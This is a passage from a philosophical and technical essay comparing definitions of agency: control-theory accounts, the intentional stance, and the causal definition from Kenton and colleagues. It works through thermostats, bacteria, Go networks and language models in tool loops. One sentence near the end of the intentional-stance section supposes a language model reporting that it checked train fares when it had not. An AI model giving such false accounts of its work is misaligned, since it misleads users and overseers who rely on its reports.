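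The shattered bowl is a weaker objection than the pendulums. Shattering the bowl removes the restoring force, while unhitching a governor leaves both the engine and the governor working but disconnected. Also, none of Bedau's pendulums measures the position of its own bob. If a sensor measured it and set the strength of the magnet, an engineer would call the result a controller. So Nagel focused on roughly the right feature. A thermostat has a separate link that carries information about the temperature to the heater, and someone can cut that link without destroying either end.

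Still, this doesn't draw a completely sharp line. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel judged independence relative to the laws known at the time, which Suppes accepted as an honest admission. Nagel had already suggested in 1961 that the distinction might not always have an objective basis. Before Newton, people who believed that every body had a natural place regarded even falling bodies as goal-directed.

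Bedau concludes that the ball has no goal because its movements have no value for anything. If a creature's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl, the object would move exactly as the ball does, but its movements would be good for the creature and would serve a goal. A thermostat would also have a goal, because people benefit from a warm room. But if the owner of the house dies, the thermostat still keeps the room at 20 °C as reliably as before, and it seems odd to say that it has lost its goal.

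### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any of a wide set of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets this definition. The system is the whole arrangement, so it includes the valley as well as the ball, and the room as well as the thermostat.

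The definition does exclude things that don't correct for disturbances. If you nudge one of several billiard balls while they are bouncing around a table, they come to rest in a different pattern. A satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back any that has escaped.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess from 1.3 to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Flint says that the starting guess can be any number, which isn't quite true of the code in the essay. The program settles on −1.414 if it starts from −1, and its guesses grow without limit if it starts from 100. These exceptions fit Flint's larger point that a system reaches its target only from a limited range of states, called its basin of attraction.

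Flint then describes three ways optimizing systems differ. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A barrier halfway down the valley stops the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it optimizes. We can separate the robot from the ball, but we can't divide a tree this way, though it grows toward its full size even after someone cuts through its trunk. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target.

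Retargetability best separates the thermostat from the ball. An electronic thermostat may store its set point as the binary number 10100, which is 20. Flipping the middle digit changes this to 10000, or 16, and the thermostat then holds the room near 16 °C. A comparably small change to a valley generally won't send the ball somewhere else. Duality is less useful because it groups the tree with the ball, although a tree more plausibly has a goal than a ball does.

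The difference is therefore one of degree, as Flint intends. Tilting a bowl by hand also gives the ball a new resting place, though the change is not microscopic. Researchers haven't settled on Flint's definition. *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the question, notes that "optimizing system" has no accepted formal definition.

### Powers on controlling what one perceives

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, held that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. Yin (2013) defends this idea in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, starting from a problem that the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein raised in 1935. Nerve signals alone don't determine a movement, because hills, wind and stiff door handles affect it too. Bernstein wrote that ten identical commands to a runner's muscles would at best produce ten ugly steps, each different from the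 others. Real runners take nearly identical steps because they use their senses to keep correcting their movements.

On Powers's account, every control system has a comparator and a *reference value*, which corresponds to a thermostat's set point. The system varies its output as much as it must to keep its input steady. Yin illustrates this with a thermostat, which keeps the room temperature almost constant while the heating bill goes up and down with the weather. An electric fan, by contrast, runs at the same speed however hot the room gets.

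To find out what a system controls, an experimenter disturbs a variable and sees whether the system cancels the disturbance. If a gust pushes a car sideways and the driver steers back, the driver is probably controlling the car's position in its lane.

Yin goes too far in concluding that all attempts to explain such systems by relating inputs to outputs must fail. A thermostat's three-line rule relates them exactly if we include its stored record of whether the heater was on. The relationship disappears only when we compare average temperatures with monthly bills.

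The theory correctly predicts that a thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor will control the sensor's reading, not the room's temperature. It also explains how someone can seek the Grail even if it doesn't exist, since a reference value doesn't have to match anything in the world. But it fits people less well, because a parent who wants a child to be safe doesn't just want to *perceive* a safe child, and would refuse a drug that produced the perception. A defender could reply that people control many perceptions at once, including perceptions of whether they are being fooled, but the parent's goal still seems to be about the child.

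Powers's definition excludes the ball because the ball has no comparator or reference value. But nobody can establish this just by watching the ball roll. The clearest way to distinguish the ball from the thermostat is to look inside them, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to avoid.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem in Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is much weaker than the title suggests. It does not prove that a controller that must contain a comparator must also contain a model of whatever it controls.

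In their setup, the system is in some state $S$, the regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is good to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which they measure by *entropy*: zero if the outcome is always the same, and higher the more it varies. They prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators always takes the same action in the same state:

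$$R = h(S)$$

If a regulator in some state chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. If the two actions have the same outcome, choosing at random achieves nothing, so the simplest regulator sticks to one.

Take a room whose heater raises it by 30 degrees, and suppose that it is always either −10 °C or 20 °C outside.

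| Outside | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | room at 20 °C | room at −10 °C |
| 20 °C | room at 50 °C | room at 20 °C |

The best regulator turns the heater on when it is −10 °C outside and off when it is 20 °C, which keeps the room at 20 °C. In the theorem, "model" means only that the regulator's actions match the states of the weather one to one. A wire from an outdoor thermometer to the heater's switch would be enough. The regulator needs no equation for heat loss, and it can't predict tomorrow's weather.

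Sometimes the regulator doesn't even need to match its action to the weather. If central heating kept the room at 20 °C in both kinds of weather, the best rule for the extra heater would be to leave it off, and a switch stuck at "off" would count as a model of the system. The theorem also doesn't require the outcome to be a good one. A regulator with a chiller that can lower the room's temperature by 30 degrees could keep the room at exactly −10 °C all year by running the chiller only in mild weather. By Conant and Ashby's measure, this is as good as keeping it at 20 °C.

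An ordinary thermostat isn't one of the best possible regulators, since it lets the room drift between two limits, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its behavior still loosely mirrors the weather, because the heater runs longer when it's colder outside. A neighbor could estimate the outdoor temperature by listening to the heater, but the thermostat stores no such estimate. Proofs that capable agents must have learned something about how their world works rest on much stronger assumptions.

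### The six systems

Rosenblueth and colleagues nearly judge the bacterium themselves, since they discuss the simple reactions of single-celled organisms. The other verdicts mostly follow from applying the definitions. Flint's verdicts apply to each system together with its surroundings.

| System | Rosenblueth and colleagues, 1943 | Flint | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Passive, so not purposeful | Only weakly | No |
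| Thermostat | Purposeful, with feedback but no prediction | Yes, and easy to retarget | Yes, though its user sets the reference value |
| Bacterium | Purposeful, with feedback but no prediction | Yes | Yes, if it controls a rate of change |
| Go network, training over | Purposeful, with feedback during a game | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Doubtful |
| Language model in a loop with tools | Purposeful, with feedback if it checks its results | Yes, and easy to retarget | Yes, if it compares results with the task |
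| Person | Purposeful, with high orders of prediction | Yes | Yes, with reference values of its own |

The stone is a weak case for Flint because it reaches the ground from any height, but a sideways push changes where it lands.

"Error" has a looser meaning for a bacterium swimming up a trail of glucose than it does for a thermostat. More glucose is better, so the bacterium has no set concentration to maintain, though we can say that it corrects its direction or keeps the concentration rising. Flint runs into the same difficulty with a person who wants to make money. A bank balance has no upper limit, so the person's goal is to have more, not to reach a particular amount.

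From the outside, the Go network appears to steer toward a win as it responds to its opponent's moves. But a network that only turns positions into moves may contain nothing that compares the present position with a won position, so it can pass the 1943 test and still fail Powers's.

Whether a language model fits this definition depends on how it works. If a user asks it to repair a program, it may run the program's tests, find that three fail, edit the code and repeat until none do. The number of failing tests is then the error. If it writes one answer and stops without checking, its behavior is more like the snake's strike. Changing a few words of the request can give the model a different goal.

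People can also set their own goals. Powers explained this with a hierarchy of control systems, in which the output of one sets the reference value for another. For example, someone who wants to be rested tomorrow decides to be in bed by eleven, and so starts looking at the clock at half past ten.

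## The intentional stance, on which an agent is whatever is best predicted from goals

We can also count a thing as an agent if we predict its behavior better by supposing that it has goals than by describing its mechanism. By this test, an agent need not contain a comparator or a stored set point.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that people can properly say that a thermostat has beliefs. He called such a statement *legitimate* if it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. A statement can be legitimate without being of much use. Beliefs are easiest to ascribe to a machine whose workings we know, such as a thermostat, but ascribing them helps most when we hardly know how something works.

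Describing a program as having beliefs can help even someone who has its complete code. Usually nobody can see a running program's state, and simulating the program along with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. But someone fixing it can often work out that it has a false belief, and then look only at the part of the code that stores that belief.

McCarthy's thermostat follows the same kind of rule as the one with limits of 19 and 21 °C. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, though the last is debatable because the thermostat has to store that fact. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which is a phrase from our language that we match to one of its states.

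If the thermometer might be wrong, McCarthy would instead ascribe one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. On this account, the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor believes that the room is at 20 °C when it is at 17. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, found the same language in the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold.

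Anyone could invent beliefs for anything, so McCarthy set conditions. Let $B(s, p)$ mean that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$. The main conditions apply to the whole assignment $B$, not to one belief at a time:

- The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another and are as consistent as possible.
- They change for good reason, because of observations, messages or reasoning, and not too quickly.
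- The machine tends to do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it believes them, unless we also ascribe a goal that involves lying.
- We ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for its behavior.

The thermostat easily meets these conditions, since its beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that suit its goal. The condition about economy rules out beliefs in stones. McCarthy was thinking of stones that lie still, but the condition also rules out beliefs in a falling stone, because we can explain its fall without them. Complexity doesn't decide whether something has beliefs or goals, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe either to a car, which is more complex than a thermostat.

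McCarthy admitted that these conditions are vague, but he doubted that two very different sets of beliefs would often satisfy them equally well. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the text is very short. But a thermostat does so little that it is like a very short text, and McCarthy couldn't say which of the two sets of beliefs he had proposed for it fit better.

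McCarthy's home heating shows how useful it can be in practice to think of machines as having beliefs. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. He concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had worked.

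### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the only test of whether something counts as an agent. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines the concept of a system whose behavior we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. *True Believers* (1981) compares this strategy with two others.

From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want. Then we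 predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance can be a powerful way to predict behavior. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the telephone repeats that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Predicting this from physics would require calculating the car's path through every intersection.

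The intentional stance doesn't usually give exact predictions. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. If we assume the player wants to win, we can rule out most of the others, even if we can't tell which reasonable move the player will choose.

Dennett holds that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. He considers an obvious counterexample, the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power.

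By the same reasoning, saying that the heater's timer wants to run the heater every other hour doesn't help us predict what it does. We would have to know its schedule already to say so, and the desire would let us predict nothing beyond that schedule.

The thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett calls it about as "degenerate" as a case can be and still interest us. Supposing that it wants the room at 20 °C helps someone who knows nothing about its wiring predict what it will do, but an engineer can easily predict that without the supposition. Little ties its beliefs to heat, since the same mechanism, connected to different parts, can control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes some quantity is too high or too low.

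Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that recognizes shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same mechanism could do, and gives us more reason to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which the thermostat starts to represent the world.

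Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a further *unity condition*. An animal may seek food in many ways in response to many different sensations. Saying that the animal is after food shows what these behaviors have in common, which a purely physiological account wouldn't do. An ordinary thermostat's behavior has little variety to unify, since it turns one heater on and off in response to one kind of reading.

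McCarthy thought that Dennett demanded too much of a system before ascribing beliefs to it. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy's notes on Dennett's essay, suggests that we can sometimes ascribe beliefs to a system without ascribing goals. It compares leaving out such simple cases to starting the number system at 2 to convince skeptics that numbers are useful. In McCarthy's later version of the comparison, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero. Nobody needs arithmetic to count one thing, but arithmetic is simpler if it includes zero and one.

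### Searle's reply

The philosopher John Searle called the claim that thermostats have beliefs his all-time favorite in the literature of exaggerated claims for computers (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) treats "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" as a metaphor. Searle thinks we naturally talk as if our tools had purposes because they are extensions of our own. He insists that whether something has a mind must be intrinsic to it. Otherwise, anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He also argues that a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which a theory on which thermostats have beliefs can't do.

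In his best-known thought experiment, Searle imagines himself locked in a room, where he answers written questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching one set of symbols to another. People outside can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. They could predict his answers very well by supposing that he understands the questions, but the supposition would be false.

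McCarthy thought that Searle had misunderstood him. His reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), says he never meant that all machinery has beliefs. Telephones and light switches don't, because ascribing beliefs to them isn't the best way to express what anyone knows about them. Thermostats sometimes do. If we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to go off. McCarthy also distinguished the person in the Chinese room from the process that the person carries out. The person understands no Chinese, but the process may, much as a computer follows only instructions in its machine language while a program running on it follows instructions in another language.

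Dennett denies that whether something has beliefs depends on who is observing it. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he argues, but whether it works is an objective fact. He uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone. Dennett thinks they would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers. But they miss a pattern unless they see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

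This answers the worry about hurricanes, since treating a hurricane as having a mind doesn't help predict it. It doesn't show that a thermostat has beliefs in Searle's sense, because Searle wants beliefs that could be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, and a thermostat has none of those. McCarthy had already refused to answer objections of this kind, because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of all together.

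Searle's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Dennett's claim about believers "in the fullest sense" than to a definition of "agent", because an agent in the broad sense doesn't have to understand anything. Even someone who thinks the thermostat's goal is a metaphor can use it to predict what the heater will do.

### Putting the two descriptions in competition

McCarthy and Dennett offer no way to measure how much better one description predicts than another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to calculate this for two kinds of description. They leave out the design stance. Describing a system as a *device* means giving its rule for turning inputs into outputs. Describing it as an *agent* means giving a goal and predicting that the system will usually do whatever best achieves that goal.

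Suppose that a system has received inputs $x$ and produced outputs $y$. Each possible device rule $d$ gives those outputs some probability. The overall probability, if the system is a device, is the average over all the rules, with a weight $w_d$ for each:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

The average for agents runs over utility functions $u$ instead:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

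Here $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent that picks one of the best actions for $u$ most of the time, but slips with probability $\varepsilon$. We don't know $\varepsilon$, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If an agent and a device are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

For example, a triangle on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and its possible goals are four balloons in different directions. It takes ten steps to the right, straight to the red balloon.

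Take the device description first, and suppose that the triangle faces the same kind of empty square throughout, so that a single rule covers every step. At the start, each direction has a probability of 1/4. Every step to the right makes another one more likely, so the second has a probability of 2/5, the third 3/6, and the tenth 10/13. Multiplying all ten gives

$$M_d = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{6}\cdots\frac{10}{13} = \frac{3!\,10!}{13!} = \frac{1}{286}$$

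If the goal is the red balloon, moving right is always the single best move, and the only thing left to learn is how often the triangle slips. The probability of a correct move is 1/2 for the first step, 2/3 for the second, and 10/11 for the tenth, which multiply to 1/11. The red balloon is one of four equally likely goals, and the other three contribute so little that we can ignore them:

$$M_g \approx \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{44}$$

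The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286} \approx 0.87$$

The agent description does better because the goal determines the right move at every step, while under the device description the triangle's preference among the four moves has to be inferred from the moves it makes. But mistakes count against the agent description more. If the triangle wastes one of its ten moves by bumping into a wall, and we keep the single rule, the figures become 1/1320 for the agent and 1/2860 for the device, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 0.68.

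### The triangle's other journeys

Orseau and colleagues ran the full calculation on a grid with walls and red, green, blue and magenta balloons. Their device rules could depend on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of square give 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules.

Each description's score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the triangle's path. Lower scores are better, and each one-point drop means the probability was about 2.7 times higher. In the example above, the device description would score 5.7 and the agent description 3.8.

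| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned toward another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
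| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

An agent doesn't have to be efficient. The route to the blue balloon is long, but it is mostly sensible and the balloon is hard to reach, so the route is still strong evidence of a goal.

An agent can also change its goal. For the triangle that switched balloons, the calculation allowed a change of goal at each step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, so changes become less likely over time. Without this allowance, the agent score is 92.1 and the device description scores better.

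The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues point out that a simple rule about turning explains the triangle's behavior without any intentions, even though one might say it "wants to avoid walls". But the comparison would have been fairer if the calculation had included avoiding walls as a goal. It wasn't among the four goals used, so the triangle couldn't have come out as an agent with that goal.

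For random movement, the device description gets a probability of 0.92, but giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula treats everything as either an agent or a device, so a high probability for one may only mean that it is less bad than the other.

The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path, and the formula doesn't depend on what moves it. That fits the intentional stance, on which a thing is an agent because of how it behaves. Orseau and colleagues suggest testing how well the verdicts match people's judgments, which these experiments didn't do.

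### One choice, and a rock in a pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, see this approach as a form of compression, since naming a system's goal should be a shorter way to describe its behavior. They object that this can't work for a system with hardly any behavior, such as one that makes a single choice between two options, because the description is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

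The formula confirms this. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and its possible goals are being on the left and being on the right. Whichever way it goes, both descriptions give that choice a probability of 1/2, so "agent" and "device" stay equally likely. They also stay equally likely if the mouse repeats its choice. For example, both descriptions give ten lefts in a row a probability of 1/11.

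A defender could reply that one half is correct, because one turn to the left is no evidence of a goal. More varied evidence does make a difference. Suppose that the mouse can see cheese, which is on the left five times and on the right five times, and that it goes to the cheese every time. The device description needs a separate habit for each side, so it gives these ten choices a probability of $\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6}$, or 1/36. If the possible goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it, the agent description gives them a probability of 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then about 0.77.

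Kenton and colleagues also object that the method relies only on what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nobody would call the rock an agent, because it fits only by accident.

The simplified calculation gives the rock a 0.87 probability of being an agent. This assumes that staying still is one of four possible moves, and that stopping the water is one of four possible goals and the only one that staying still serves. Under these assumptions, ten steps of staying still have the same probabilities as ten steps toward the red balloon.

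But this depends on the weights. In the more general version of the method, Orseau and colleagues give each device rule a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and they suggest weighting goals similarly, which expresses McCarthy's condition about economy in numbers. "Stay still" is about as short as a rule can be. If it takes 5 bits and the goal of stopping the water takes 10, and both predict the rock perfectly, the rock is 32 times as likely to be a device as an agent.

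The reply works for the rock, because the rock's behavior is so simple, but not for a complicated accident. If someone filled in a huge table of Go moves by rolling dice, and the table happened to win every game, it would count as an agent under this method. Such luck is so improbable that the method would rarely give a wrong result this way in practice. But if an accident can't be an agent, then no record of behavior is enough to define an agent. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had other effects.

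Weighting by length also causes a technical problem. A program that finds the best moves for any given goal is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, so anything we can describe as an agent also has a device description, which is longer only by the length of that program. To make the distinction between agents and devices matter, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device descriptions for computing time as well as length. But agent descriptions get no penalty for the time spent planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by, for example, counting the length of the goal twice. That may be sensible, but we can't determine by observing the system whether to count it twice or three times.

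### Internal states as beliefs

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor brought a system's internal states back into the account. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), they define an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a belief about the outside world, expressed as a set of probabilities. Whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, the assigned belief must change as Bayes' theorem requires.

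Biehl and Virgo added goals in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (2022). (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions by a decision-maker who can't observe everything that matters.) Their definition also requires the system's actions to be the best ones for some goal, given the beliefs assigned to it. An agent is then a system together with an interpretation that assigns it beliefs and a goal in this way.

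This definition is closer to McCarthy's conditions than to Orseau and colleagues' calculation, because it puts requirements on beliefs and how they change. It also limits what we can ascribe to simple things. A thermostat that stores only whether its heater was on has two internal states, so it can have at most two beliefs. But the definition gives no way to choose between interpretations if several fit, and it doesn't allow for the slips that everyone makes.

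### How the six systems come out

Orseau and colleagues discuss the stone, the thermostat and the Go network but don't calculate probabilities for them. The other verdicts come from applying the tests.

| System | McCarthy | Dennett | Orseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No beliefs | No, physics predicts it better | Device |
| Thermostat | Three beliefs and one goal, but little benefit | Barely | On the borderline |
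| Bacterium | A few beliefs at most | Yes, in a minimal way | Near the borderline |
| Go network, training over | Beliefs about particular positions | Yes | Agent |
| Language model in a loop with tools | Yes, if its statements fit its actions | Yes | Probably agent |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Agent, even after a change of goal |

A thrown stone follows a parabola, and supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path.

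The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. Which predicts better depends on what we want to know. If the heater is on at 20.5 °C, the goal of staying near 20 °C suggests that it should turn off, but it stays on until 21 °C, as the rule predicts. To predict how warm the room will be after a cold front or with a window ajar, we can use the goal without calculating heat losses.

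The bacterium, similarly, keeps swimming while the glucose is increasing and otherwise tends to turn in a random direction. This short rule predicts its next movement, but the bacterium's goal is a quicker way to predict where a whole population will end up.

Orseau and colleagues consider the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. It is the clearest case of a purely reactive system that counts as an agent on this view. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. The network counts as an agent even though its policy is frozen and it may contain nothing that represents winning. To calculate the probability that it is an agent, though, we would need to know the best moves in every position it faced.

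We can usually predict what a language model in a loop will do much better from the user's request than from the model's billions of parameters. If the task is to book the cheapest train on Friday, we can predict that the model will look up fares and compare them, though not which words it will use. McCarthy's condition about assertions is harder to meet. If a model reports that it has checked the fares when it hasn't, we have to ascribe to it either a false belief or a goal that involves lying, and perhaps neither will help us predict what it does next.

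The intentional stance works best on people, but it doesn't work perfectly even on them. Dennett accepts that when someone holds contradictory beliefs or is deceiving themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Two accounts of the person may then predict their behavior equally well, and better than any other account.

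## The causal definition, on which an agent would act differently if its actions had other effects

On the causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues count a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit as an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They don't count a rock that happens to fit a pipe, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

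To apply this test, someone has to change the effects of a system's actions, or at least imagine changing them, and see whether the system acts differently. A record of what the system has done isn't enough, unlike in the calculation that compares agent and device descriptions.

### Causes, graphs and mechanisms

According to the Causal Incentives Working Group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023), one event causes another if changing the first from outside would also change the second. Such an outside change is called an *intervention*. A cause is *direct*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing it still changes the effect when the experimenter holds all the other variables in the set fixed.

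Take a room with an electric heater and a thermometer that controls nothing. Switching on the heater warms the room and raises the reading. Warming the thermometer in your hand raises the reading but doesn't warm the room. The room's temperature therefore affects the reading, but not the other way round. The heater affects the reading only indirectly, because if something else kept the room at exactly 20 °C, the heater would make no difference to the thermometer. A *causal graph* has one arrow for each direct cause:

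$$\text{heater} \to \text{room temperature} \to \text{reading}$$

The arrows show which variables depend on which, but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a *mechanism* variable, the rule for how it responds to its direct causes. The mechanism for the room's temperature is the equation that subtracts 0.02 of the temperature difference and adds 0.6 °C from the heater. Insulating the loft changes this equation, while opening the door for a minute only changes the temperature once.

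People who build causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, insulating the loft doesn't change how thermometers work. Agents break this assumption because an agent's policy, the mechanism behind its actions, changes when the agent learns that other mechanisms have changed.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left one. The graph is short:

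$$\text{choice} \to \text{position} \to \text{cheese}$$

Here "cheese" means whether the mouse gets any. A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can move right and find the cheese there, or slip left and find it there instead:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing right succeeds 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so the mouse should go right. If the cheese probabilities are swapped, so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, choosing right succeeds 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. A mouse that knows about the swap then goes left. The same thing happens if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

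| Mouse moves as it chose | Cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the last row the cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse should choose right, because it will probably slip left.

Some changes are poor tests because even an agent would have no reason to act differently. If the chance that the cheese is on the right drops from 90% to 60%, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time, so it is sensible for the mouse to keep going right. If either probability is exactly one half, both choices are equally good. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar problem for a later measure of goal-directedness, which is that if the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good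 as any other way of trying to get it.

### Telling a decision from a goal

The mouse's choice responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is. Two further experiments help show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be in a particular square.

In one test, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so if the mouse adjusts to changes in where the cheese is, it values the cheese for its own sake.

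In the other, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should now stop responding when the cheese moves, since its choice no longer affects where it ends up. If it still turns toward the cheese, something other than the consequences, perhaps the smell, is changing its behavior.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure. Their first algorithm takes every pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 pairs, counting each direction separately. The algorithm then disconnects variables from their effects, as in the two experiments above. The second algorithm labels the variable at the start of a link between mechanisms a goal, and the variable at the end a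 decision, if the link survives when the first variable loses its effects but disappears when the second does. A third algorithm does the reverse, deriving the links between mechanisms from a diagram of decisions and goals.

They prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, including which decisions and goals belong to the same agent, if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
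- Every agent makes the best choice for its goals in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent with several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to their consequences in the way just described.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

Two more theorems show that translating a diagram of either kind into the other and back returns the original, though in one direction this needs an extra condition.

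These are demanding assumptions. Real mice make mistakes, and nobody can rewire every cause in a real environment. The method also goes wrong when a person and a robot share a goal, because it then treats them as a single agent. The theorems show that the right experiments would find the agents if adapting in this way is what makes something an agent. They can't show that it is, because the fourth assumption already says that only decisions adapt in this way. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which summarizes the 2023 journal version, says that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

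Replying to comments on the post presenting the research, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, wrote that the work's main value is to clarify concepts. In his view, it matters that someone could run the experiments in principle, even if nobody does.

### A heater that cools

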